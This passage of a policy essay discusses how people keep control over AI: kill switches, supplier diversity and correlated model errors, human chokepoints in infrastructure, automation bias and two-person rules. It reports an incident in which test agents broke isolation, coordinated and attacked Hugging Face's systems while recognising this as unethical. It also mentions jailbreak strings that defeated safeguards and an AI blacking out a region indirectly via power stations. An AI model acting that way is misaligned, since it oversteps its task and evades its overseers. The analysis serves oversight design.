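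Supporters have the weakest answer to the objection that some copies of a model may be beyond the developer's reach. A legal order to a developer cannot stop a model that is running on someone else's servers, and the California report acknowledges that such models are difficult to disable. The German broadcaster DW also notes concerns that models may one day be sophisticated enough to bypass a kill switch. Colgan and colleagues think that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. California's plan for independent tests with cloud providers partly addresses that criticism. But neither the plan nor the federal bills would clearly specify whose orders the operator of a rented data hall should obey, though that operator may be the only person able to reach the right breaker.

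## Does using several suppliers and models spread control?

An AI model is easier to switch off when another supplier can take over its work. But separate suppliers may depend on the same model or data centre, in which case they can all fail together.

### Vendors, models and infrastructure

A buyer can diversify by vendor (the companies it pays), by underlying model (the weights that produce the answers), or by the owners of the chips, clouds and networks that the models run on. Having one kind of diversity does not guarantee the others.

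Suppose a clinic buys a note-taking tool, an appointment chatbot and a billing program from three different firms. If all three firms send their requests to the same model, the clinic still depends on a single model. It may not know this, because a software firm can change models without telling its customers.

| Arrangement | Vendors | Models | Clouds | An event that would stop everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
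| Three products that use one model | 3 | 1 | 1 or more | The developer withdraws the model |
| One model bought through three clouds | 3 | 1 | 3 | The developer withdraws the model |
| Three models bought through one cloud account | 1 | 3 | 1 | The cloud fails or closes the account |
| Three models from three developers on three clouds | 3 | 3 | 3 | A flaw, law or supplier that all three share |

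Shared infrastructure is often hard to see from outside. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted the messaging app Signal, the game Fortnite and the AI search service Perplexity, three otherwise dissimilar services that all rent computers from Amazon. Chip supply is even more concentrated, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the advanced AI chips that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. If TSMC stopped production, chips already in data centres would keep working and buyers would have some time to react, but every supplier would run short of new chips at the same time.

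### How much does a shared cause matter?

Reliability engineers have studied such common-cause failures since the 1970s. Their most common way of estimating the risk is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explain that the model splits a component's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that it shares with the other components, and the rest happen independently. If each of n suppliers fails with probability p in some period, the chance that all of them fail together is roughly

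βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If three suppliers each fail with probability 0.01 and their failures are independent (β = 0), all three fail together with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), the probability that a shared cause stops all three is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. Independent failures add less than one in a million to that. Shared causes therefore make a total failure about a thousand times more likely.

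In this example, a second supplier still cuts the risk substantially, from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 925. A third lowers it only to about 1 in 1,000, and a fourth makes almost no difference. After the second supplier, the buyer would do better to spend the money on reducing β.

A tenth is a high but plausible value for β. A checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, gives 0.5–5% for the units that process signals and 1–10% for sensors and devices such as valves. Even at 0.5%, three suppliers would fail together about once in 20,000, or 50 times as often as independent ones. These values rest on expert judgement about industrial equipment, so they don't transfer directly to AI companies, and Rausand and Lundteigen mention the criticism that the checklist's scores seem somewhat arbitrary. The model also assumes that a shared cause stops every component, which is too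 pessimistic if a fault would stop only two of the three suppliers.

Engineers distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, which is whatever the components share that exposes them all to that cause. Coupling factors include shared software, maintenance staff, procedures and location. A buyer of AI services can do little about root causes, such as a developer releasing a bad update, but it can reduce coupling, for example by choosing models that run in different clouds and having different people set them up.

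### The argument over software monoculture

In September 2003 the security analyst Dan Geer and six colleagues published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. Almost every desktop computer ran Microsoft Windows at the time, so anyone who found a serious flaw in it could attack nearly all of them, and each infected machine could help infect the rest. The group argued that avoiding a Windows monoculture was the only way to prevent "massive, cascading failures", as eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* recounted three years later. They also proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the machines in a critical industry.

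Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, later found three flaws in the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010). First, two computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs, updates and settings. Even the Storm worm, which was particularly virulent, infected only 1 to 10 million of the more than a billion machines it might have reached. Second, diversity is expensive, and a company may be safer with one system that experts have secured than with two that its staff only partly understand. Third, two or three operating systems offer far less diversity than the hundreds of kinds of potato that protected South American farmers from blight. If an intruder can enter a network through its weakest component, adding another component may make the network less secure.

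Another objection, suggested in the post *Monoculture Debate* on a Princeton University technology policy blog, is that the market will fix the problem because people tired of attacks have a reason to leave the most popular product. A reader replied that even if three operating systems each had a third of the market, a worm that captured every machine running one of them could use those machines to attack the whole internet. Diversity would not prevent such an attack, but it would leave two-thirds of the machines working, which matters to hospitals that have to keep running during the attack.

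Programs written by different people can also fail together. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a program from the same specification, then ran the programs on a million test cases. Each program was reliable on its own, but two or more failed on 1,255 of the cases, far more than if their failures had been independent. Several programmers had made mistakes on the same hard cases.

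On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The software tried to read a 21st piece of data when it had only 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had failed, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again before they could receive a fix over the network, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, the largest in America by revenue, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft's. Six days after the update, CrowdStrike said that about 97% of the affected Windows installations were working again.

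Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers. This partly supports Schneier, since most Windows users ran other security software and were unaffected. But he expected differences in security software, among others, to protect people, and here a single security product caused the failures. The machines that failed also belonged disproportionately to airlines, banks and hospitals, which can afford such products. A company that had split its Windows servers between two clouds would have lost both halves if they all ran Falcon, though its Mac and Linux machines would have kept working.

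Releasing updates in stages is cheaper than buying a second product. CrowdStrike had sent the update to everyone at once, and afterwards it promised to release such updates in stages. An organisation that uses an AI model can do something similar by moving a tenth of its work to a new version and waiting a week before moving the rest. This protects against a bad release, but not against a flaw that both versions share.

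### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many organisations making decisions with the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed it in 2021 with a model of two firms hiring from one pool of applicants. In the model, an algorithm ranks applicants a little more accurately than either firm's own recruiters, and each firm gains by using it whatever the other does. But if both use it, an applicant whom it wrongly ranks low gets no second opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that in some cases the two firms together would hire better people if neither used the algorithm. So buyers acting in their own interest may not choose a diverse enough range of algorithms.

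In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied whether systems that share components also fail the same people. They found that systems trained on the same data reliably did. Results were mixed for systems that shared a foundation model (a large general model that companies adapt for particular tasks) and depended on how people had adapted it.

These studies left open how much the language models on sale differ from one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers counted only the questions that both models got wrong and measured how often they picked the same wrong answer.

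| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if both guessed at random | 13% | 33% |

In the HELM data, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a much larger effect. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on their mistakes 13 or 14 points more often than an average pair. In the Hugging Face data, sharing a company raised agreement by about 7 points and sharing an architecture by about 8, compared with 5 for accuracy. Because accuracy raised agreement in both datasets, a buyer who picks the three highest-scoring models should expect them to be less independent than three models picked at random.

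On HELM, a model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were related. A buyer could have signed contracts with both companies and believed it had a second opinion.

Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who sit the same exam also share misconceptions. Some of the agreement may also come from wrong answer keys. Later checks of MMLU, the question set behind the HELM data, found errors in roughly 6% of it, and two models that both give the true answer to a mismarked question are counted as sharing a mistake. This would inflate agreement most among the best models, which make few real mistakes, but it probably does not explain the whole pattern. In a third test, 20 models rated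 how well applicants' résumés fitted various jobs, and the more accurate models again made more similar errors, though accuracy was measured against human ratings, which are themselves subjective.

The same study used those résumés to simulate hiring. If 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants and chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants presumably had weak résumés that any recruiter would have rejected, so only part of the gap comes from shared mistakes.

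Studies of open-ended tasks have found similar convergence. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett reported in 2025 that models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did, which makes it less likely that the questions alone explain the similarity. Later that year, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor about time. Most answers described time as a river, and most of the rest described it as a weaver.

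There is some older evidence on whether models would fail together under attack. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings of text that broke the safeguards of openly available models, then tried them on commercial ones. They got GPT-3.5 to comply with up to 88% of harmful requests, but Claude 2 with only about 2%. The models have changed since then, but the result shows that one attack can work on several companies' products, though another supplier's model may resist it.

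Shared errors also weaken the common idea of having one company's model check another's. When Kim and colleagues used a model to mark other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A checker from another company is still better than none, since it would catch the mistakes it doesn't share, but its approval is weaker evidence than a fully independent check would be.

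### Many copies of one model

An organisation can run thousands of AI agents, all copies of one model. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident over six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for the safety organisation Redwood Research.

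OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. During the attack's main phase, 533 agents were active on their shared message board, and more than 90% quickly joined in. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

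The 90% figure needs some care because most of the agents on the message board had received a task that was impossible to complete honestly and had gone looking for a way to cheat, so they were not a random sample. One OpenAI researcher also noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they joined. Whatever the reason, it applied to hundreds of agents at once. They had the same weights or the same developer, were in the same situation, and read the same messages, so they had almost every coupling factor in the beta-factor model.

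Shared errors matter for any safeguard that relies on how many agents agree. Suppose a bank lets a payment through only if three copies of a model approve it, and each copy has a one in a hundred chance of being fooled by a cleverly worded invoice. If the copies erred independently, such an invoice would get past all three once in a million times. But if whatever fools one copy nearly always fools the others, it gets past them almost once in a hundred times, so three checks protect the bank little more than one would. Human key-holders can also err for a shared reason, such as a false briefing, but unlike copies of a model, they aren't identical.

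The investigators ran into this problem themselves when they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They found that Sol often sided with the agent in the transcript. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out, because copies of the same model had taken part in the incident. A model from another developer would have been a more independent reader, even if it shared some of Sol's blind spots.

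### What a second and third supplier cost

A buyer with three suppliers has to connect its software to each model, write and adjust instructions for each one, and test the results. It has to repeat the tests whenever a model changes. If each supplier releases a new version every two months, the buyer has 18 rounds of testing a year, compared with 6 for a single supplier. Staff also have to learn how three systems behave, and may learn none of them well.

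Each supplier with access to the buyer's data gives intruders another way in. If each has a 1% chance a year of letting an intruder through, using three suppliers instead of one raises the yearly risk from 1% to about 3%. But if any one of the three can do the job alone, a complete loss of service becomes much less likely. A buyer can get much of the benefit with less of the risk by keeping a second model tested but giving it access to live systems only when the first one fails.

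Only a handful of developers make models that can do the most demanding work. Several are American, so the US government can order all of those to stop. A buyer can guard against this by keeping its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Nobody can withdraw that copy, which also means that only the buyer can switch it off. Government officials who want both secure supply and a working kill switch will have to decide which matters more for each kind of model.

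### How quickly could users switch?

Anthropic's customers lost a model without warning in June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic announced the same day that it had to disable both for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

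Anthropic also sold Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A customer with accounts at all three still had only one model, and lost access to it through every one of them.

This was an easy test of switching. Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June, so customers had had only three days to become dependent on them, and most could go back to what they had used the week before. Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers could choose a replacement under the same contract and with the same passwords. Losing a model they had used for a year, or a whole developer, would be much harder to deal with.

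A single security concern could also lead a government to suspend models from several suppliers. The government issued the order because it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let users find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says its own tests showed that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing this, but if it is right, officials who applied the same reasoning consistently would have had grounds to suspend the obvious substitutes for Fable 5 too.

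A supplier can also cut off a customer for commercial reasons. In June 2025, while OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the coding company Windsurf, Windsurf said that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before ending most of its direct access to Claude. Windsurf looked for capacity from other companies that sold Claude and let users connect with their own Anthropic accounts. A second vendor was useful even though the model was the same, because Claude was still on sale.

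How long a switch takes depends on what the buyer has done beforehand. If its software sends requests through a router connected to several models, staff can redirect them in minutes, but they may then need days to rewrite instructions that suited the old model and check the new one's answers. If the data are medical or financial, lawyers may have to approve a new supplier, which can take months. Falling back to a weaker model from the same developer avoids most of these delays, but leaves the buyer with that developer's faults.

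Security companies interviewed in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* advise organisations to list every process that depends on a model, identify the provider behind it, and avoid relying on one provider where they can. The companies sell security products, but such a list would have shown that the clinic's three vendors all used the same model. They also expect smaller firms to be more exposed, since large companies can afford a wider range of models.

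Even a well-prepared buyer may find that its second supplier has too little spare capacity. Suppose two equally large suppliers serve the whole market and each uses 80% of its computing capacity. If one fails, the other faces demand equal to 160% of its capacity and can serve only five-eighths of it. With three such suppliers, the two survivors could serve five-sixths. To fully cover the loss of any one supplier, each would have to keep half its capacity free in a market of two, or a third in a market of three. Chips are expensive and demand is high, so no supplier is likely to leave that much idle unless customers pay for it. A hospital that only has an account with a second supplier would compete for the remaining capacity with everyone else who had lost the first. It would be better off if it had a contract reserving capacity for emergencies and had decided in advance which of its services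 should get that capacity first.

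## Which decisions and chokepoints should stay with people?

Some functions can't be duplicated. A hospital can sign contracts with two AI suppliers, but a region has one grid operator and a country usually has one central bank. In such cases, people can keep leverage over AI by performing the function themselves, or at least by making its most important decisions. They can't do this everywhere without giving up most of what makes AI useful, so they need a way to choose which functions and decisions to keep.

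### A test for chokepoints

A function is a chokepoint if many other functions depend on it, nobody can replace it quickly and its holder can withhold it. Whether people can undo a wrong action also matters in deciding which functions to reserve for them. The answers below are rough judgements.

| Function | What depends on it | Time to replace | Can the holder withhold it? | Can people undo a wrong action? |
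|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid control | Nearly everything, within hours or days | Years, without a manual fallback | Yes | In hours or days, unless equipment burns out |
| Payments between banks | Wages, trade, the banks themselves | Months or longer | Yes | Only if the recipient cooperates |
| Weapons release | Few civilian functions | Varies | Yes, by refusing to fire | No |
| Chip supply | All new computing capacity | Several years | Yes, but users feel it slowly | Mostly |
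| Cloud administration | Thousands of organisations at once | Days to months | Yes, within minutes | Only with backups the administrator can't reach |
| Training new AI models | Little at first, perhaps a great deal later | Months, if a competitor can do it | Only in part | Not once copies have spread |

Grid control and payments between banks are the clearest chokepoints. Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's system for large payments, moves more than $4 trillion on an average working day, and a payment is final once the Fed has processed it. By contrast, a bank can refund a card payment made in a shop.

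A decision can be worth reserving for people even if it gives them no economic leverage. Weapons release is hardly a chokepoint, since almost nothing else depends on it, but most people would still want a human to make that decision because nobody can undo a launch.

Everyone who builds data centres depends on the chip supply, but no single decision controls it. Human leverage over it is spread across thousands of jobs in chip factories and at ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Requiring a person to sign every export order would preserve little of that leverage if robots did all the work.

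Which cloud administration decisions should stay with people depends on precautions that customers may not have taken, such as keeping backups with another provider. In May 2024, Google's cloud service deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and its more than 600,000 members could not use their accounts for about a week. Google later explained that one of its staff had left a setting blank a year earlier, which caused the software to delete everything after a fixed term. UniSuper recovered with the help of backups, some of them with another provider. Nobody had chosen to delete the fund's systems, and requiring a person to confirm any such deletion would probably have prevented it.

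Nothing depends on a new model before it is trained, but banks and hospitals might depend on it a year later. Faults from training may also stay hidden until the model is in wide use. These are reasons for people to keep the decision to start a large training run, although a developer that decides against a run has no leverage if a competitor goes ahead.

The result also depends on how finely one divides the work. Grid control includes many small adjustments, and an error in almost any one of them would be harmless. A grid operator could leave these to software and keep a short list of decisions for people, such as disconnecting a region, changing the settings of protective equipment, and choosing which areas to restore first after a blackout.

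### What governments have already reserved

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty, and it defined no terms and set up no inspections. In the annual defence act the following month, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. Congress did not pass a stricter 2023 bill, sponsored by Ted Lieu and others, that would have denied funding for any autonomous launch without meaningful human control.

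Under these texts, machines may still detect an apparent attack, estimate its size, and recommend a response. The Biden administration went further in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it. Human involvement in informing the decision matters because a president who sees only what a machine reports may have little left to decide.

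For other weapons, the main American text is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must approve such weapons before development and again before use, but some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

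Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including some in electricity, gas, water and road traffic. The supplier must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The system's users must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) point out in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation.

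The Act may also leave out some AI systems that control infrastructure. It covers AI used as a "safety component" of infrastructure, which its preamble describes as a system that protects people or equipment but is not needed for the infrastructure to function. An AI system that decides how much each power station should generate might not fit that description, even though it would have far more control than a pressure alarm. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

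Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, though in the first two cases the person can still demand human intervention. The article doesn't cover an AI system that blacks out a city, because that isn't a decision about anyone's personal data.

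The word "solely" seems to offer companies an easy way around the article: have an employee click "approve". The EU's highest court narrowed that loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. California's legislature has tried something similar for employment with SB 947. The version sent to Governor Newsom requires an independent human evaluation whenever software plays a significant role in disciplining a worker, according to Mondaq's *Legislation Limits AI Use In California Workplace Decisions*.

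### New rules for infrastructure

American states have begun to legislate on AI that controls infrastructure, but have so far reserved little control for people. When an AI system wholly or partly controls a critical facility, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires the operator to write a reasonable risk management policy, but allows this to be done after the system is deployed. An earlier draft would have required the operator to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Legislators removed that requirement, along with the words "shutdown capabilities" in the bill's title. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, a bill approved by a House committee, would also limit regulation of computation and require risk management policies.

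California considered a much stronger rule in 2026, SB 1011, described in the California Senate Rules Committee's *Utility Infrastructure AI Safety, Oversight, and Workforce Protection Act* (2026). The bill would have given the state's utilities regulator until January 2028 to write standards for AI at electricity and gas companies. People would have had to review and approve any AI that was high risk, safety sensitive or likely to have a material effect on operations. The regulator could also have banned a model that threatened safe, reliable or affordable service.

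Unions sponsored the bill, partly to protect jobs. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill's definition of AI was broad enough to cover outage management and power plant control software that utilities have used for decades. Other opponents doubted that the regulator had the expertise, and the committee acknowledged in its analysis that the regulator might have to judge each use separately. Cost was a smaller obstacle, since the regulator would probably have spent in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. On 28 May 2026 the bill's author, Senator McNerney, had it moved to the inactive file, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026).

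The mandatory national cybersecurity standards for the American grid come from NERC, which is responsible for the reliability of the North American power system. According to a post on Energy Central, a power industry website, these standards neither allow nor forbid AI, because NERC drafted almost all of them before generative AI became important. Voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners suggests adding points where people can intervene when an AI system is changing a plant's control logic, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. But none of the state measures that have become law requires a utility to put a person in charge of the decisions on the short list above.

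### Approving, supervising and setting limits

A person can control a machine by approving each action, by watching it with the power to interrupt, or by setting limits before it starts. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four modes of oversight. In the first, people have no role during routine operation.

| Mode | What people do | What happens if nobody responds | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
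| Fully automated | Design the safeguards beforehand | The system acts | Balancing electrical load within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and interrupt or take over if necessary | The system acts | Predictive maintenance, steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approve each important action | The system waits | Restoring service, reconfiguring a network |
| Human in command | Set goals, safety limits and rules for escalation | The system acts within the limits | Crises and disaster recovery |

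For Sharma and Pursiainen, the crucial difference is between supervising and approving. If a supervisor falls asleep, the system keeps acting as if the supervisor had agreed to everything it does, but a system that needs a person's approval can't go ahead while that person is asleep.

People can't keep decisions that have to be made faster than they can react. Suppose an operator needs 60 seconds to notice a problem, understand it and press the stop button. If the AI system can do serious damage in 5 seconds, the operator can only report it afterward. Protective devices on power lines disconnect a fault in about a tenth of a second, and grid operators handed that decision to machines long before AI. For actions this fast, people can keep control only by deciding in advance what the machine may do and enforcing that limit with something the machine can't change.

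NERC is dealing with one such problem now, having seen large electricity users, a category that includes data centres, cut or swing their demand within seconds, which leaves grid operators little or no time to respond. NERC addressed its voluntary May 2026 guideline to these customers and their equipment manufacturers as well as to the grid companies it regulates, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026). If operators have no time to correct a swing, the equipment has to be designed to prevent it.

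Slow decisions leave time for a person to approve them. Restoring a grid after a blackout takes hours, and a mistake can black it out again, so it is usually worth taking a few minutes to have a person approve each major step. The decision to start training a large model is slower still, and a developer that plans a training run for months has time to get a person's approval.

Limits set in advance depend on somebody foreseeing what could go wrong. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that crises in infrastructure regularly go beyond anything in an AI system's training data, and those who write the limits will miss some of the same surprises. They therefore want organisations to automate routine balancing but have people take over strategic choices when a failure spreads. They acknowledge that stress and too much information impair human judgement in those situations. Their proposal is reasoned, but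 nobody has yet tested it in a control room.

### When approval becomes routine

The main objection to reserving these decisions for people is that formal authority can turn into routine approval. A person receives a recommendation, lacks the time or information to question it, knows that it is nearly always right, and agrees. The law counts this as a human decision, but the outcome is the same as if the machine had acted alone.

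People tend to follow a machine's wrong advice and to miss what it fails to point out, which psychologists call automation bias. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students performed a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to mention, while those without it missed only 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time, although their other instruments showed that it was wrong.

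Experts also follow wrong suggestions from AI, and experience only partly protects them. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The radiologists never classified the same images without suggestions, so the study doesn't show how many of these errors they would have made anyway.

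Outside the laboratory, incentives weaken human review further. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A fairly simple program had flagged the requests, and the doctors signed them off in batches. Cigna disputed this account. If the figures are right, training the doctors in critical thinking would not have helped, because the company had organised the work so that nobody needed to open a patient's file.

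In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded, drawing on evidence of this kind, that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He also argued that the policies do harm because they make government use of faulty algorithms seem acceptable and shift the blame for errors from the people who bought the algorithm to the clerk who was supposed to catch them. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it.

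Green was writing about algorithms that assess people, such as those used for bail or welfare benefits, where the reviewer's job is to improve thousands of ordinary decisions. Reserving a chokepoint for people is instead meant to ensure that someone can refuse on the rare occasion when it matters. Someone who reviews routine claims badly might still refuse a proposal to black out a city, because it is harder to approve without thinking. This reply has some merit, but it is difficult to test, and people who have approved every proposal for five years may not recognise the unusual one.

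People usually cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who in 1983 judged a warning system's report of an American missile launch to be a false alarm. Energy Central's *“Human in the loop” isn’t enough* asks what might have happened if the system had been able to argue with him, by appealing to his trust in it or his duty to the dead. The post's evidence is a lawsuit over a chatbot user's death, a very different setting from a control room. But the post identifies something that older experiments on automation bias left out, since the aids in those experiments gave a recommendation without trying to persuade anyone who doubted it. The post suggests vetting operators carefully and, for the gravest actions, requiring several people to agree.

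### Making refusal possible

Those who still want people in charge can answer the objection by setting conditions for real authority and checking that those conditions are met. The person needs enough time to decide, and information that doesn't come from the system making the proposal. Petrov had some of this information. Ground radar had not confirmed the five missiles the system showed, and five seemed too few for a real first strike.

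Changing the order of work also helps. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues made some participants commit to an answer before seeing an AI system's suggestion, and used other methods to slow people down. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an employer that lets staff choose the design will probably lose the benefit.

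People must also be able to reject an AI system's proposals without being punished. The blackout of August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The joint investigation recommended protecting grid operators from liability and retaliation if they disconnected customers under approved guidelines. Operators who overrule an AI system need the same protection. Without it, approving a proposal is safer for them than rejecting it, because they can blame the software if they approve a bad proposal but must explain themselves alone if they reject a good one.

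Finally, an organisation can measure how often people refuse an AI system's proposals, but the raw rate is not very informative. Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals, 10 of them bad. A careful reviewer might reject exactly those 10. A reviewer who rejected 10 at random without reading any would have the same 1% refusal rate and would most likely catch none of the bad ones. A rate of zero over several years is suspicious, but it could also mean that the system made no serious errors.

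Planting errors gives a better measure. Airports insert false images of guns and bombs into X-rays of real luggage and record whether the screeners notice. A grid company could do the same by mixing 30 faulty proposals a year with the real ones and blocking their execution. An operator's authority to reject proposals is useful if they catch 27 of the 30, but not if they catch only 3. The company should also count the good proposals that operators reject, since they could catch every planted error by refusing everything. The planted errors need to be as subtle as real ones, and they may still differ from what an AI system would propose if it were trying to deceive.

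### Disconnecting a region

Suppose an AI system advises the control room of a large power grid. On a hot afternoon, it proposes disconnecting the northern region within 12 minutes. It estimates a 30% chance that a line will otherwise overload and collapse the whole grid.

The region is using 3,000 megawatts and its own power stations are producing 2,400. Once it is separated, it will be 600 megawatts short, so a fifth of its demand must be cut immediately or its power stations may trip and black out everyone there. Refusing to cut power can be just as bad. The investigators of the 2003 blackout concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented it. The operators there did not know they were in trouble because their alarm software had failed without any warning. After the decisive line went down, most of the remaining collapse took about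 seven minutes.

Suppose disconnecting the region would cost $200 million and a general collapse would cost $2 billion. By the same comparison of expected costs that applied to suspending a dangerous AI system, disconnecting is worthwhile if the chance of collapse is above 10%. If the AI system estimates the chance at 30%, the operator should approve based on that figure. But an operator who has no other estimate is in effect leaving the decision to the system. If the true chance is 3%, the operator will do the arithmetic correctly and still black out part of a region when the risk didn't justify it.

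The operator therefore needs another way to estimate it. Switching takes a minute, which leaves 11. The operator might spend 3 of them phoning the neighbouring grid and two substations to ask what their own meters show, and 4 running the case on separate software that the AI system can't alter. That leaves 4 to consider less drastic remedies, such as cutting 300 megawatts of demand or raising output at a power station near the weak line. The AI system may not have listed these, so the operator has to know the network well enough to think of them. It would also help to know the system's record. CISA advises operators to learn how a system's false alarms compare in number with real events. If the system has recommended disconnection 25 times and been right once, the operator should be slow to agree.

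The operator must be allowed to say no without calling a manager, and the AI system must have no way of opening the breakers itself. If a warning leaves only 90 seconds, the operator won't have time to decide, so the company should plan for that case beforehand. For example, simple automatic relays could cut a fixed amount of demand when the frequency falls. The company can then treat no response from the control room as a refusal, because the relays will contain some of the damage if the warning was right.

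An AI system that can't directly disconnect a region from the power grid might still control the power stations inside it. It could then reduce their output until the lines into the region overload and their protective relays disconnect the region, without anyone having decided to do so. To keep control of that decision, people also have to control the relay settings and limit how far the system can shift the flow of power without their approval.

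## Do two-person rules work, and would they work for AI?

An operator who can disconnect a region without anyone else's help can also do it by mistake, for a bribe, or because somebody has lied to them. Organisations that worry about this use two related arrangements, both much older than AI. A two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together to take a critical action. Separation of duties splits a process so that whoever starts an action cannot also approve, carry out and record it.

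### Nuclear weapons

An American missile silo has two launch keys, placed too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed, as The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains. Similar precautions apply to moving and repairing the weapons. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires units to mark "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Both must have passed a reliability screening, know the task's safety requirements and be able to spot a wrong step promptly, so a bystander doesn't count as the second person. The guard at the entrance doesn't count either, and two people with only provisional clearance may not form a team.

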